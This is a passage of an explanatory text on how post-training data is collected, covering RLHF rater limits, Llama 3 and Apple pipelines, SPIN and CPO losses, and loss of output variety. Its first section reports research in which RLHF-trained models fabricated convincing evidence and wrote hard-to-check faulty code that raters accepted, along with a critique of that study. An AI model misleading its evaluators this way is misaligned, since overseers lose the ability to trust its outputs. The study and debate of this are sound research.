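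If raters miss certain errors, RLHF may teach a model to make them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

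For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests. The table's last column covers only tasks the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
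|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The raters made an effort, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. For the questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters thought of.

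With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. If about half of the model's answers were right, keeping only those that raters approved would have lowered its accuracy, so the gap as Song and colleagues define it would be negative.

The experiment is weaker evidence about RLHF than it appears. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the stories were cut so short in training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models were given none of the story text. Neither the model nor the reward model could learn much about which answers were right, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

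When Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using the full stories and a newer model that could process them, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the version with the task-specific reward or repeat any of the tests with people. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short.

Their result undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading without making them more accurate. It doesn't change the finding that raters, given three minutes for a long story, accepted most of the well-argued wrong answers they saw.

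### Where the gap is real, absent or reversed

People probably judge better than they write when a good answer takes a long time to find but faults are easy to see, as with verse, puzzles, the wording of a short text, and code that comes with thorough tests. There is little evidence from people themselves, but the reasoning study suggests that even moderately accurate judges could improve on what they and their peers produce.

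Raters judge answers little or no better than they write them when the answer is very short, or when it depends on a fact that they don't know and won't look up. They judge worse than they write when they have to check a fluent argument against a long source in a few minutes. A person who read the whole source and answered the question unaided would do better than those raters did.

Raters can judge some parts of the answers to many chat prompts but not others. A rater who compares two explanations of the origin of the word "gaol" can tell which is clearer but probably not which gives the correct Latin root. Training on that comparison teaches the model to explain clearly, but it may also reward an invented etymology.

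## How developers changed the way they collect data

A rater who picks the better of two answers often notices a fault in it, and fixing that fault takes less work than writing a new answer. Llama 2's raters recorded only which answer they preferred and how strongly. For Llama 3, Meta also asked raters to edit the answer they preferred. By then, selected answers generated by the model had replaced most of the human-written demonstrations.

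### Choosing, editing and selecting for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, annotators chatted with the latest models and saw answers from two different models at every turn. They picked one and marked how much better it was on a four-level scale like Llama 2's. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels, which makes sense given that Llama 2's reward model had done little better than chance on close pairs.

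Annotators could then improve the chosen answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had already tried the second method on summaries of Reddit posts. For some prompts, Meta therefore had three ranked answers:

$$\text{edited} > \text{chosen} > \text{rejected}$$

In the earlier stuffed zucchini example, a rater picks the shopping list with amounts, then deletes the cup of zucchini pulp. The choice alone doesn't show why the rater liked that list, but the edited version differs from the chosen one only in the pulp, so the pair gives the reward model direct evidence about that item.

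Meta's researchers assume in their ranking that every edit is an improvement. In OpenAI's Reddit project, raters sometimes preferred the original summary to the version someone had tried to improve, so some of Meta's edits probably rank too high.

Next, the latest model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selected the best one. Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected answers along with other data, then applied DPO to the newest comparisons. The resulting model generated answers for the next round.

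Meta says that models generated most of the training data and that people curated only "small amounts". It gives an exact breakdown for languages other than English:

| Source of multilingual fine-tuning data | Share |
|---|---:|
| Existing language-processing datasets | 44.2% |
| Translated reasoning problems | 34.6% |
| Answers selected by the reward model | 18.8% |
| Human annotations | 2.4% |

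Even the 2.4% consisted mostly of open-ended prompts from linguists and native speakers.

Model-written answers also had faults. In early rounds, they contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Meta scored answers with both the reward model and Llama 3. The two scores often differed, and Meta kept answers that got a high score from either model.

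Meta's smaller models improved when trained on code written by a larger model, but its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did not improve when trained on its own code and sometimes got worse. To give the largest model new information, Meta ran the programs that model wrote against tests and asked it to fix the failures. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model corrected them.

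Selection also did not improve results when the model had to use tools such as a search engine. For these tasks, annotators chose between two messages at each step, or edited one if both had major problems.

### Apple's claim about human annotations

Apple made a stronger claim than Llama 2's "often competitive". Its 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, says that with guidance from reward models, its models' answers in some domains were "on par with, or even superior to, human annotations". Apple gives no win rate or number of examples, and doesn't say who made the comparison. It doesn't name the domains either, though it goes on to discuss mathematics, coding and tool use.

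The claim is easiest to believe where Apple could check answers without raters. It compared maths solutions with known answers when it had them, and otherwise used a language model to judge them. For code, the model wrote several solutions and a set of tests for each problem, and Apple kept the solution that passed the most tests. This produced 12,000 training examples. But for tool use, Apple used model-written data for tasks that needed a single tool, then turned to people for tasks with several tools and steps.

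Apple also had a practical reason to use model answers, since maths demonstrations require expert writers. It collected answers from a "committee" of models trained in different ways and used a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt. Apple trained its small on-device model on more than a million of the selected answers.

Apple continued to use human-written demonstrations alongside model-written answers, according to its next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). In that report, graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of the preference data, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts.

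### Recipes in which models write the answers

Some open developers have gone further and fine-tune on answers from other developers' models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 models. According to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the fine-tuning data for the reasoning version, Think, contains about 2.3 million answers, all written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct, a version that answers directly, trains on about another 2.2 million examples, for which Karouzos and colleagues list OpenAI models as the sources.

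*It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe that replaces the human text in pretraining too. Models generated the whole corpus, called SYNTH, which already contains instructions and answers in the right format, so there is no separate fine-tuning stage. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones, even though the other models were also fine-tuned on about 100,000 conversations. These are very small models, so the lead might not hold for large ones. SYNTH also depends indirectly on human writing, because the models that generated it learned from human writing.

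### A loss in which the human answer always wins

Developers who do have human answers must decide how much to trust them. Two training methods from January 2024 make opposite assumptions.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) assumes that the human answer is always better. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, take a set of demonstrations that a model has already learned from and have the model answer the same prompts. They treat each pair as a comparison that the demonstration won, so they need no raters. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is

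$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y')}{p_{\text{old}}(y')}\right)$$

$y$ is the human answer and $y'$ is the old model's answer. The loss falls when the new model gives the human answer more probability than the old model did, and gives the old model's answer less. A smaller $\lambda$ allows a larger change. The new model then replaces the old one and the process repeats. It stops when the model's answers come from the same distribution as the human answers, because the adjustments then cancel out.

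This is a problem if the model is already better than its writers. Suppose writers make a certain mistake in 20% of their answers and the model makes it in only 10%. Under ideal conditions, Chen and colleagues show that one round changes the model's probabilities to

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the model's error rate rises to 14% after one round and 17% after two, then continues towards 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that human data limits how well the method can perform.

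The "human" answers in their experiment came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so the experiment doesn't test what happens at that ceiling. One prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel, and the supposedly human answer begins with a disclaimer about having no access to current data. The model being trained made up percentages in its own answer, but stopped doing so after one round of SPIN. Over four rounds of training on answers from stronger models, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2.

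### A loss in which the human answer can lose

In contrastive preference optimization (CPO), the human translation can be the rejected example. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, collected three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model, ALMA. They rated all three with two automatic scoring models, then used the translation with the highest average score as the preferred example and the one with the lowest as the rejected example, and ignored the other. The human reference scored highest between 17% and 27% of the time, depending on the language, compared with one third under an even split.

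The loss for one sentence is

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log p(y_w) - \beta \log p(y_l)\big) - \log p(y_w)$$

The first term makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap counts. The second term is ordinary SFT on the winner. Unlike SPIN, CPO doesn't use the old model's probabilities, which saves memory and time. Meta added a similar SFT term to DPO for Llama 3, at a fifth of the weight.

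Training ALMA to avoid worse translations helped more than training it to copy better ones. For translation out of English, SFT on the preferred translations alone left ALMA's score on one automatic metric roughly unchanged (82.7 before, 82.4 after), while CPO raised it to 85.7. In a small human test on 400 Chinese sentences, bilingual raters scored the CPO model's English translation higher 37.5% of the time, ALMA's higher 22.2% of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time. The test didn't include the human references.

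CPO relies on the scoring models being right. If they score a worse translation higher, the loss makes the better one less probable. The evidence that machine translations were better than the references also came from these scoring models, and it was mixed. For translation into English, one scored GPT-4's version above the reference 79% of the time and the other 54%. For translation out of English, the figures were 49% and 38%.

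Xu and colleagues give a doubtful example of a flawed reference. They fault the reference "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" for not spelling out CEP, the abbreviation for Haiti's electoral council. GPT-4 and ALMA wrote that Martelly had been selected by or for the council for the fifth time.

But Martelly was Haiti's president, and the council was the fifth formed under him. The sentence comes from FLORES-200, whose creators had professionals translate English sentences into other languages. So the English "reference" is the original, and the Chinese "source" is a mistranslation of it. The mach translations reproduced the mistake. It may be reasonable to train a translation model to follow the Chinese, but this example doesn't show that a machine wrote better English than a person.

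### What people still write

People still write many of the prompts. Meta looked for mathematical skills that Llama 3 lacked and asked people to write questions that would teach it those skills. Apple had native speakers write hundreds of test prompts in each language, because its raters found translated prompts unnatural.

Developers now collect some demonstrations by having annotators correct a model's output instead of writing full answers. On Apple's 2025 platform for tool use, an annotator makes a request and watches the model carry it out. If the model makes a mistake, the annotator can go back to that step, correct it and let the model continue. The corrected sequence becomes a demonstration, and Apple keeps the abandoned attempts as branches. Human translators do similar work when they correct machine translations for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

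Models can even draft grading rubrics, the lists of criteria for judging an answer. For *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phones, Anthropic's Claude Code drafted the tasks and rubrics. People then reviewed and refined them, and carried out every task themselves.

Specialists still write complete solutions, such as the memos and spreadsheets that professionals supplied for GDPval. But GDPval and *iOSWorld* are tests, so they don't show how much specialist writing developers use in training.

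### How selection narrows variety

Training a model on the answers raters choose also teaches it their tastes, and each round can make the model's answers reflect those tastes more strongly. Suppose a model's answers are half chatty and half dry but otherwise equally good, and 60% of raters prefer the chatty ones. If raters choose between two random answers and the model learns to copy the winners, the chatty share rises to 55% after one round and 77% after six.

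A reward model can do this much faster, because it gives the majority's favourite the higher score every time. If it picks the best of ten answers, a dry one wins only when all ten are dry, which happens once in 1,024 prompts. After one round, the training data is almost entirely chatty, even though 40% of raters prefer dry answers. Real reward models also score other qualities, so the change would usually be slower.

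*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If developers repeatedly retrain a model only on selected outputs from that model, its average reward reaches the maximum and the variation in reward disappears.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how the variety of Olmo 3's answers changed during training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

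| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large loss of variety during SFT to its narrow data, since only two models wrote the answers. Instruct, which started from Think's SFT model, regained some variety when it trained on answers from more sources. But no version trained on human demonstrations alone, so the study can't show how much variety human demonstrations would have preserved.

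Some of the loss of variety was useful, because it came from removing wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. The trade-off between quality and variety was clearest in stories. An AI judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct to those from the pretrained model more than 97% of the time, but the number of effectively different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

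*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares human-written and model-written training answers. The models' answers were about three times as long on average and scored lower for variety (80 versus 89 on one measure).

Jiang and colleagues, who also ran the test with metaphors about time, made the best-known measurement of repetition in finished chat models. They had each model answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and used software to rate how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

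Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that two answers to the same prompt will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and vocabulary. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the repetition. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can say whether the models repeat themselves more than people would. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models can still produce some of the variety that seemed to be missing.

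Researchers can sometimes trace repetition to particular training texts. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 20,000 stories from the prompt "write a story", and half of them included a lighthouse. One sample has a keeper called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the same pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's fine-tuning data.

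Keeping human text in the training data should help preserve variety. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), variety always collapses if model text replaces all the earlier data in every round, but can remain stable if developers add model text to human text instead. Raters' tastes may also change as they read more model-written text. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this feedback and finds that mixing in fixed reference data leads to a single stable outcome. It does not establish how much reference data would preserve a chosen level of variety at the lowest cost.
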